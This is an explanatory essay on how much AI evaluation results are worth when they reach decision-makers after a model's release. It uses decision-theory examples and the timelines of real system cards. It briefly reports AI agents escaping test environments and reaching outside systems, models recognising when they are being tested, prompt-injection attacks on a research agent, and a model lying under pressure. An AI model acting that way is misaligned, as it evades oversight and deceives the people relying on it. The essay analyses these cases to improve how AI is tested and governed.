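# What AI Evaluation Results Are Worth When They Arrive After Public Release

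## Release, late results and the decisions that remain

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish many of the results with it. Testing continues after release, and some results that the developer had on launch day reach other people only weeks later. A late result is one that reaches a given decision-maker after the model's public release. Its value depends on what that person can still do. For example, a developer can fix a fault months after launch if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

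### What an evaluation measures

The most familiar evaluations measure capability. Testers might set a model a hundred exercises in breaking into practice computers and count how many it completes. Evaluations of behaviour measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it misleads its user or cheats on a task it cannot finish. Specialists call such a tendency a propensity. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to examine propensities as well as capabilities. CSET gives the example of hallucination, the tendency to present invented statements as fact. Testers can also try to get past a model's safeguards, which are measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as a trained refusal or a filter on requests and answers.

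The differences matter once a model is in service because they call for different repairs. A developer who learns that a certain wording gets past a filter can change the filter without changing the model. A dangerous capability is harder to remove. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to what developers can do after launch, notes that the common method of training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs but leaves it able to produce them.

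No evaluation measures risk directly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that a capability score shows what a model can do, but somebody still has to work out how that ability would lead to harm. The score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Later users may have better tools or make more attempts than testers did, so a low score on launch day is fairly weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

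Some results arrive late because somebody was slow or chose to wait, but others could not easily have come sooner. O'Brien and colleagues expect testing before release to miss some dangers, and others to appear only when people find ways to get more out of a model already in service, for instance by connecting it to new tools. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes results from before release less reliable.

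### Where results appear and who produces them

Developers report many of their results in a system card, a published report on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards (some developers say "model card"). They can add to a card after launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists dated addenda next to the original cards. Most readers of a card never test the model themselves. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that policymakers and ordinary users rely on the results that developers disclose, partly because reading a score requires no computing. These readers therefore can't take unpublished results into account.

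An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model. Well-known examples are METR, a nonprofit that studies how much models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023. It wrote twelve in partnership with the developer. It wrote the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), without any company's involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

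That access largely determines when an evaluation can start. An evaluator with an agreement can begin when the developer hands over the model, which may be before launch. Without an agreement, it has to wait for the public release, so all its results come after that.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside testing so far has gone through the same kind of interface that customers use. They argue for placing evaluators inside the company instead, with access like an employee's, and for detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Such evaluators could learn of a fault very early, but the public could still learn of it up to three months later.

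### The steps of a release

A model is often released in several steps, so an evaluation result can come too late for one step but in time for the next.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often put their most advanced systems into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make this decision than about how they decide on public launches. Charnock and colleagues describe incidents in which AI agents used inside developers' companies got out of their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. An evaluation finished the day before the public launch can therefore be late for people whom internal use has already put at risk.

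The developer may next offer a limited preview to chosen customers or researchers, and then general access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. At both steps the model is normally hosted, meaning it runs on servers that the developer or a partner controls. The host can change the model or switch it off, and a fix reaches every user at once.

Some developers go further and publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it privately. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing the weights as irreversible. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can delete a listing, which hinders casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

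Staged access means releasing a model in steps, to wider groups or in less reversible forms, with a decision before each step. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which the developer first opens a hosted model, looks for dangerous features, perhaps trains the model further, and publishes the weights only if confident that the remaining risk to society is minimal. The pause between steps has to be long enough to learn something. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes it as time for watching for misuse and studying possible harms, and adds that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A release isn't really staged if the developer pauses for two weeks and then carries out a decision it had already made.

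The tests also have to fit the release step. A strong filter on a hosted model does little to reduce the risk of releasing the weights, because people who download the weights can run them without the filter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards intact and without them. The gap tends to widen as models get larger.

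### The three dates behind a late result

Whether a result is late depends on when testers ran the test, when the decision-maker learned the result, and when the public learned it. These dates can be far apart, as the example of an invented model called Wren shows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer's staff begin to use Wren |
| 23 March | The developer tests Wren's safeguards; reworded requests get past the refusals in 30 of 100 attempts |
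| 25 March | The executive in charge of the launch reads this result |
| 31 March | Forty companies get a preview |
| 14 April | Wren opens to the public as a hosted model, with a system card that omits the safeguard test |
| 28 April | An outside evaluator, which got access on launch day, finishes a capability test with an unexpectedly high score |
| 30 April | The developer receives the evaluator's result |
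| 12 May | The developer publishes an addendum with both results |
| 16 June | The developer plans to publish the weights |

Going by the addendum alone, both results were four weeks late, which is correct for outsiders. A bank that signed a contract on 15 April didn't know how easily reworded requests got past the refusals. The executive, however, had known about this weakness for 20 days before the launch, and could have postponed it, ordered a repair or judged the fault tolerable. The developer learned nothing new from the publication in May, but the bank now had a reason to add its own filter, and everyone had grounds to ask why the launch went ahead.

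Nobody, including the developer, had the capability score on 14 April, so it could not have influenced the launch. The developer could act on it from 30 April, 12 days before the public heard anything. Neither result is late for the decision about the weights, because both were public five weeks beforehand.

So the time between release and publication, which outsiders can measure most easily, doesn't show whether the developer didn't know the results or knew them and had not yet published them. Outsiders can seldom get the missing results from another source. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), only one party had reported a score, so the public would have had to wait if that party had delayed publishing.

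A result should identify the model version tested as well as the date. If Wren's developer had retrained the refusals on 6 April, the figure of 30 in 100 would describe a version the public never used, and the addendum would alarm people about a fault the developer might already have fixed. Outside evaluators face the same problem when they test early. The EU's code treats 20 business days of access as appropriate for most evaluations, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cautions that a model can change enough in that time that the evaluators' version no longer represents the one on sale.

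### Which decisions are still open

A late result is useful as a guide to action only if it could change someone's choice, and quite a few choices remain open after launch.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the model or its safeguards | Developer | A hosted model and a known fault |
| Restrict users, features or uses | Developer or host | Control over access |
| Withdraw the model | Developer, sometimes at a regulator's request | Control over access; downloaded copies remain |
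| Delay or cancel a further step | Developer | A step not yet taken |
| Change the tests for the next model | Developer and outside evaluators | A fault that could recur |
| Buy, limit or drop the model | Customers | A result that they can see |
| Prepare defences | Software maintainers, suppliers, public agencies | Enough detail to act on |
| Investigate or demand measures | Regulators | Legal powers and evidence |

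A patch repairs a specific fault in a model already in service, or in its safeguards. If no patch is ready, the developer can restrict access instead. O'Brien and colleagues list many ways to do this: blocking certain users or serving only approved ones, capping the number of requests, shortening the text the model can take in at once, stopping customers from training the model further, or forbidding high-stakes uses. A more drastic step is to withdraw the model, either by suspending it temporarily or, at the extreme, by destroying it. O'Brien and colleagues limit their advice to hosted models because they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable once people have the weights.

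How much harm a withdrawal does is less settled. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* says that a developer that has opened a hosted model only to selected companies can update or retire every instance "with minimal disruption". This seems right for a preview but much too optimistic for a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications, send those customers to a competitor and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The same finding might therefore justify withdrawal in the first week after release but only a narrower restriction in the tenth month.

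Postponing the next step is usually less disruptive, because nobody yet depends on access they don't have. In Wren's case, the developer could keep the hosted model running under tighter limits and not publish the weights in June. It could also add the reworded requests to the tests for Wren's successor, even if Wren has already gone out of service.

Customers and defenders depend on what the developer or the evaluator tells them. A customer can keep the model away from sensitive work or choose another model. Defenders protect others from what a model makes possible. They include maintainers who repair vulnerable software and firms that control the sale of materials that could be used in biological weapons. Because defenders don't need any control over the model, their decisions are among the few that a late result can still inform after the weights are public. But the result has to be detailed,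 because a maintainer can't tell what to repair from a statement like "The model has advanced cyber capabilities."

Regulators' powers vary by country, and the EU's are unusually explicit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can run its own evaluations and demand access to a model to do so. A provider that refuses faces fines. Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if such an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the Union. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments in preliminary talks, the Commission can make them binding. The enforcement powers start on 2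 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall can end access to a hosted model, but if the weights are open, it can make the provider take down its own copy and can't remove the copies that others have downloaded.

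## How the value of a result falls with time

Decision theory can put a number on what a late result is worth. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result before making it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value is the expected payoff from making the best choice after each possible result, averaged over those results, minus the expected payoff of the best choice on present knowledge. If the best choice is the same whatever the test shows, the difference is zero and the result has no value for that decision.

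Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply this to a company that already has an AI agent in service. If the company can't make repairs, or has set its repair schedule in advance, it pays for the tests and gains nothing from them. The tests would be just as pointless if repairs were free and unlimited, because the company would repair everything without testing. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a company can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

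*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it. In their reporting template, Reuel and colleagues ask which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as stopping a launch or adding a safeguard. If a developer can't answer this about a test due after launch, the test will probably do little to inform its decisions.

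### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer offers a hosted model for 200 days. There is a 10% chance that the model has a certain flaw, which would do 1 unit of harm a day. (A unit can be any amount of money or damage, as long as harms and costs use the same scale.) A patch costs 30 units, including the disruption to customers, and prevents 80% of the harm still to come. The developer can run a test that detects the flaw in 80% of models that have it and raises a false alarm in 10% of models that don't.

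Without the test, the developer is better off not patching the model, because a patch on launch day would cost 30 units and save an average of 16 (10% of 80% of 200).

Out of 1,000 such models, the test sets off an alarm for 80 of the 100 that have the flaw and 90 of the 900 that don't. A model that sets off the alarm therefore has a 47% chance of being flawed (80 out of 170). Patching after an alarm on launch day saves about 75 units on average and costs 30, so the developer should patch, for a gain of 45. Since the alarm goes off 17% of the time, the result is worth 7.7 units. If there is no alarm, the chance of a flaw is only about 2%, and the developer should still leave the model alone.

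The same calculation works for any later date. With R days of service left, the test finds a real flaw 8% of the time and the patch removes 0.8R units of harm, or 0.064R on average. The developer spends 30 units in 17% of cases, or 5.1 on average. The result is therefore worth 0.064R − 5.1. If that is negative, the result is worth zero, because the developer can ignore an alarm.

| Days left when the result arrives | Average gain from patching after an alarm | Value of the result | Value if the test made no errors |
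|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45.3 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| 140 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| 40 | −14.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

A result that arrives on day 60 has lost half its value, although only 30% of the model's service life has passed. The value falls faster than the time left because the patch costs the same on any day, while the harm it can prevent keeps shrinking. Once fewer than about 80 days remain, the result is worth nothing for patching, though people are still using the model and the flaw may still be hurting them. A more accurate test stays useful for longer, and one that made no errors would keep some value until 37.5 days before the end of the service life.

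Health economists had to correct their calculations for the same reason. They used to multiply a trial's value per patient by the number of future patients, excluding only the trial's participants. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) shows that they should also exclude everyone treated outside the trial before it reports. Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012), in *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, add that nobody knows in advance when a trial will report. They simulate a trial of a breast cancer drug in 2,000 patients, which can report only after 388 of them have relapsed or died. It might not report within the drug's useful life, in which case its value would be negative. In the example above, the value never falls below zero only because the test is free. If the test cost 2 units, it would be worth running only if the result could arrive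 with at least 111 days left.

Now suppose that the developer published the weights on day one and a patched version reaches only 10% of the copies in use. If all copies do equal harm, the patch removes 8% of the remaining harm instead of 80%. After an alarm on day one, it saves 7.5 units on average but still costs 30, so the result has no value for patching, even on that first day. A better test wouldn't help, because even a developer certain of the flaw would save only 16 units. The patch would have to reach about 40% of copies to be worth issuing after an alarm on day one. The result may still be useful to customers and defenders, and some real developers have learned of problems before publishing weights, when they could still withhold them.

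### What the example leaves out

Suppose the developer in the example had a second possible response, a filter that costs 10 units and removes 40% of the remaining harm. The filter becomes the better response to an alarm once fewer than about 106 days are left, and the result keeps some value until 53 days are left. When results arrive late, a cheap, partial measure therefore tends to be better than a thorough repair.

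The example also spreads the harm evenly over the 200 days. If half of it came in the first 30 days, perhaps because attackers rushed to exploit a new model, a result on day 60 would be worth only 0.2 units instead of 3.9. But harm can grow as more people adopt a model. If it rose steadily from zero to 2 units a day, the total would still be 200, and the same result would be worth 6.5. So the number of days since release can be a poor guide to a result's value. A developer needs to know how much harm is still to come, which depends on how people use the model.

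Repairs also take time. R should count from the day the patch takes effect, so if the patch takes 20 days to build, the result loses its value 100 days before the end instead of 80. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI job interviewer called Zara, whose interviews were scored by reviewers in batches, roughly every two weeks from March to August 2026. In that time, the company made only three changes to the production code that affected the agent's behaviour, and none between 12 April and 16 July. If a finding from late April needed new code, the fix took more than eleven weeks to arrive.

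A result also loses value if the model or its surroundings change after the test. Zara's reliability moved noticeably even between the logged changes. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about Zara's current reliability was as large as the biggest shift they had seen between code versions. They call this figure imprecise because it rests on a few sudden jumps, and it comes from a single agent. Still, it means that a result can arrive promptly and lose its value while the developer delays acting on it.

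Rival models can also lower a result's value, at least for deliberate misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to publish weights, builds on the argument that the risk of an open model has to be measured against its substitutes. The same applies to patches. If half of the harm came from people who would simply switch to a rival with the same capability, the patch would prevent half as much harm, and a launch-day result would be worth 1.3 units instead of 7.7. If three quarters of the harm came from such people, the result would be worth nothing. This doesn't apply to a flaw that hurts ordinary users by accident, such as wrong advice about medicines, unless the rival has the same flaw.

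The largest omission is probably a result's value for the next model, which the developer can test for the same flaw. That value stays roughly level until the developer has made its final choices about the next model and then drops sharply, rather than shrinking steadily with R.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

A developer can act on a result about an open-weight model only if it arrives before the weights are published. According to a theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, it is strictly better to postpone a final decision if you can first see evidence that might change it. The theorem assumes that the evidence is free and the delay has no downside. The second assumption rarely holds for an AI release, so the developer has to compare the downsides of waiting with what it stands to learn.

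Economists worked out this comparison for nature conservation in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently studied irreversible choices such as building on wild land. Someone who builds now can't restore the wilderness after learning what it was worth. Waiting keeps the option to build later, so it has an extra value, even for people who don't mind risk, that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits misses. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

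If publishing the weights in the worked example brings a benefit of 0.15 units a day, the total over the 200 days is 30 units. With the same chance of a flaw and the same test accuracy as before, publishing at once also brings 20 units of expected harm. The net gain is 10 units, so publication looks justified.

But suppose the test result is due on day 20, and the developer waits for it and publishes only if there is no alarm. The developer then publishes in 83% of cases and gains 27 units of benefit each time, an average of 22.4 across all cases. In 2% of cases the test misses a flaw that does 180 units of harm, which reduces the average by 3.6. Waiting is therefore worth 18.8 units, nearly twice as much as publishing at once.

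*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains the difference between two ways to state the advantage. Quasi-option value measures what the developer gains from learning, given that it waits. Waiting 20 days and then publishing without looking at the result would be worth 9 units, so the quasi-option value is 9.8. The option value used in finance, which Dixit and Pindyck developed, measures the net gain from waiting instead of publishing now, which is 8.8 here.

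This result would be worth waiting up to 104 days for. If the daily benefit of publication were twice as high, the limit would fall to 25 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, similarly finds that the best delay before general release is shorter when delay is more costly and longer when the new model is a bigger jump in capability.

Launching at once can be better than waiting if the developer can reverse the release. Suppose the benefits, harms and test were the same, but the model was hosted and the developer could withdraw it without loss. Launching at once and withdrawing the model after an alarm would be worth 19.8 units, slightly more than waiting. If each withdrawal lost more than about 6 units, waiting would be better again. The health economists Eckermann and Willan make the related point that once a health service has adopted a treatment, the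 cost of reversing the decision lowers the value of further evidence.

A developer can also choose an option between full release and no release. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, cautions that some of the standard conclusions need changing when there are many possible levels of development. Staged access gives a developer such a range. By holding back only the weights, the developer gets some of the early benefit and can still decide later whether to release them.

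The public may not be able to follow such a choice. *Real Option AI* (2025) treats a developer's releases as either easily reversed patches or rarer changes of direction that are harder to reverse. It predicts that the developer will publish fewer evaluation cards and release notes just before a major change. If that is right, outsiders would see less evidence at the time when it could matter most to them.

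### When only use can reveal the harm

The argument for waiting assumes that the result will arrive whether or not the model is in use. But some harms appear only after release, so waiting reveals nothing about them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes how earlier economic models of AI differ on this point. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which favours delay. Gans assumes that society learns through adoption, which can favour faster release if the release is reversible.

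*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies a regulator that learns an activity's effects only after allowing it. The regulator can later order the firm to undo the activity, at a cost. The paper shows that the regulator should block the activity beforehand only if the expected effect is harmful and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold.

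A product might have a 40% chance of bringing 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods and a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, with the second period counting five times as much as the first. The product is harmful on average, but if the regulator can undo its approval at no cost, approving it is worth 1.8 units. Approval loses 0.2 in the first period and gains 2 in the second, because the regulator keeps the product only if it is good. The regulator has to undo its approval 60% of the time, so approval is worthwhile as long as undoing it costs less than 3 units. If the two periods count equally, that limit drops to a third of a unit. The case for releasing a product in order to learn about it is therefore strongest when most of its useful life is still ahead.

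A limited release can reduce the harm from learning this way. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can offer an AI system to a small group, see what happens, and then release it widely or withdraw it. A larger group makes the trial more likely to reveal something but exposes more people to harm. If the release is irreversible, the trial loses its value because nobody can act on what it reveals. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example.

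*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) combines testing before approval with learning afterwards. It finds that the best policy uses three cutoffs for the probability that a product is good. Before launch, the decision-maker abandons the product if the probability falls to a low cutoff, releases it if the probability reaches a high one, and keeps testing in between. After launch, the decision-maker withdraws the product if the probability falls to a third cutoff between the other two.

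Suppose the cutoffs were 40%, 60% and 90%, and a test lowered the probability that a model is good from 95% to 75%. This result would be a reason to delay a launch and test further, but it would not justify withdrawing a model that had already been released. A developer that keeps the model in service therefore isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence. But the fact that the result doesn't justify withdrawal is a poor defence of having launched without the test.

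### How later testing changes what developers do before launch

The discussion so far takes the developer's behaviour before launch as given. But a developer that expects later tests may prepare differently, and the economic models give opposite predictions about how.

The threat of later exposure can make a developer more careful. In the model by Henry and colleagues, an unregulated firm launches at once without testing and never withdraws, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. If a regulator commits to withdrawing the product when confidence in it falls below a set level, a firm that launches with more confidence can expect to stay on the market longer. The firm therefore tests for longer before launch if testing is cheap enough. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find a similar effect after launch, when the firm knows more than the regulator. The firm may give up some profit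 and behave better to avoid a reversal.

The promise of later repair can also excuse an early release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) studies software companies that can issue patches. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a company has a reason to release software with more bugs and fix them once the market has grown. This isn't always bad for customers, who get the product sooner. In the paper's model, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, while competition leads to an earlier release of the higher-value product. But the model only covers buyers who weigh bugs against early use, so its results are less reassuring when an AI model's flaw hurts people who never chose to use it.

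In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the risks are real but says "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." Guerreiro and colleagues' model partly supports this, since limited use can reveal harms. But it also predicts that a developer left to itself will expose too many people, because it doesn't bear most of the harm and tends to be optimistic about how large it will be. This optimism also weakens the threat of later penalties, because a developer that is sure its model is safe expects to pay almost nothing.

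Good regulation after release can discourage a company from looking for harm beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating the product's harms. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, discovering the harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the regulator would ban such a product, the firm could avoid the ban by revealing the harm, but it would still have no reason to look, because the efficient fine would take all its profit. The regulator can restore the incentive by threatening a ban without proof of harm when the expected harm is small, or by limiting fines when it is large. Both remedies lead to some worse decisions after release.

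This result should be applied to AI with care, because Figueroa and colleagues have in mind products that are hard to modify once somebody finds the harm, like asbestos or lead paint. Open weights fit that description fairly well, but a hosted model doesn't, because early knowledge of a flaw might let the developer repair it cheaply before anyone imposes a fine.

A developer can also make it harder to act on later results. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm that can choose how costly its activity is to undo will make it more costly than is best for society. They suggest that Facebook did something like this by integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make a break-up more expensive. An AI developer could do the same by encouraging businesses to depend on a model before the main results arrive. A later finding would then have to be much worse to justify withdrawing the model.

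Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone other than the developer can act on the result. In the model by Henry and colleagues, the careful firm faces a regulator that has committed to withdrawing bad products. A developer that only promises to keep testing its own AI model faces no such threat, and its promise may do little except make the launch easier to defend.

Suppose the developer in the worked example bears only a third of the harm but the whole cost of the patch, which is 30 units. When an alarm arrives on day 60, a patch would prevent 53 units of harm on average, but only about 18 of those would fall on the developer, so it won't patch. The threat of a 13-unit penalty for leaving the alarm unanswered would be enough to make it patch.

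## What system cards show about timing and about the model in service

A penalty for ignoring a test result works only if someone outside the company can learn the result. For most models, the main place to find it is the system card. In 2025, several cards came out weeks after the model or not at all. OpenAI and Google published cards sooner for their main models in autumn 2026, but even a card published on launch day may describe a different model from the one people are using a few months later.

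### Release dates and publication dates

| Model | First release | Card or safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025, as a preview | Six-page card in mid-April; fuller version on 27 June | About 3 weeks; about 3 months for the fuller version |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate card planned | – |
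| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | After 17 July, no later than 20 August 2025 | Between 8 and 42 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Only the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September, with three later rounds of changes | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026, to selected partners | 13 October 2026 | 13 days after the first partners |

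Deep Research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, complained that OpenAI had published no system card or safety results for it, though it had published a card for another model, o3-mini, two days earlier. The card came out on 25 February, 23 days after the Pro launch. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI was opening the tool to its $20-a-month Plus subscribers the same day, so they had the card from the start.

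Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that model cards were "forthcoming", but a week later Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that none had appeared. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the first card came three weeks after the release and was six pages long. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a revision from 9 May, put off the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available. The current version on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates from 27 June. By July the card had 17 pages, including eight on the most severe risks and half a page on outside testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

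OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. According to AllSides (2025), OpenAI justified this to TechCrunch by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had shown some risks below OpenAI's limit for release. Without new results, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

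Grok 4's dates are harder to establish. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page gives the release date as 9 July. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was still no card eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives only a "last updated" date of 20 August, so an earlier version may have appeared in between.

People disagree about whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed its own system card. OpenAI released it together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the card covers only Thinking. The usual argument against a separate card is that Pro is the same model using more computing power. It probably works through each question several times and returns the best answer, so tests of the underlying model would cover Pro too. OpenAI made this argument for o3-pro in 2025, when it referred readers to the o3 card.

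More computing can change a score, though. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, eight independent attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time. A system that could recognise the right answer would then score far higher than the model it runs on. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as good enough for most purposes, but it also ran the biology tests on the Pro version, because the model was close to a danger threshold and more computing could raise its score. By the same reasoning, any Pro version needs its own tests when the ordinary model is close to a threshold. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.5 describes how it evaluated the Pro version, according to a summary by the website 4o4-ai.

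The autumn 2026 releases look better. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), only a limited set of organisations had access at first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. Those users could therefore read the card before they could use the model.

Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google began with a small group of cybersecurity partners. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, which is also the date Google gives for Argon's card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing, including one on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced another model in *Gemini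 4 Carbon* on 28 October. Google's list of cards, whose newest entry is from 5 November, doesn't include that model, but the company may have covered it in another document.

A system card published on time can still contain late results. OpenAI changed the Astra card, dated 3 September, on three days that month. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly. For the previous 19 days, anyone who consulted the card to choose a model for a clinic saw the wrong scores. Earlier, on 9 September, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. It lists these changes at the top of the card, so readers can see that not every number dates from 3 September.

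### Late publication and late testing

As in the Wren example, a late card doesn't mean the tests were late. Google told Nolan and Kahn that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. If so, the results were late only for outsiders. These included American universities, because Google was making the model widely available to college students at the time.

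Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the April card might be thin because Google still hadn't finished its safety tests, or because it was holding back the results until the model left its preview stage. Google denied breaking its commitments. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major public releases, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But when a model is labeled a "preview", people can disagree about whether it has been released yet, even if anyone can use it.

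The public evidence doesn't show which explanation was right. Google named the kinds of test it had run but gave no dates or results. Similarly, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but didn't say what it found.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is more informative. OpenAI says it ran a final round of tests before the Pro launch and used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing of selected risks. If so, the delay served some of the purpose of staged access, though this is the company's own account, written after the event.

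The two kinds of lateness need different remedies. If the developer already has the results, a publication deadline gets them to customers sooner and makes it harder to launch despite a bad result. If the developer hasn't finished testing, the same deadline may only produce a short card on time. A simple improvement would be to include in each card the date the developer finished each test, so that outsiders could see which results were available at launch.

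### What outsiders could do with the cards

The Deep Research system card would have been more useful to users three weeks earlier. The tool reads web pages, so an attacker can hide instructions in a page for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. In one group of tests that included images, attackers got a random location into the final answer in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI's repairs and in 1 of 38 afterwards. With these results, a company could have told staff who relied on the tool to check for planted content. It couldn't have worked out how often such attacks would succeed, because with one success in 38 attempts the true rate could still be above 10%.

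The Grok 4 card contained a result that biosecurity agencies would have wanted in July. xAI tested the model without safeguards on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. The API version got 60% right and the web version 71%, while human experts score 22.1%. The comparison is rough because xAI used only the questions without images. xAI had added filters to block help with biological weapons, so the risk depended heavily on how well they worked. The card gives no separate figure for how often the filters fail.

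xAI also reported that Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's risk framework, which came out at about the same time, sets the limit for release at 50%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. An outsider could thus check that the model had passed without learning much about the danger that the limit was meant to control.

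Most customers have only the card to go by, but Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, ran its own tests. It found the model less aligned than others it offers through the same programme, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on resisting attempts to get past its safeguards.

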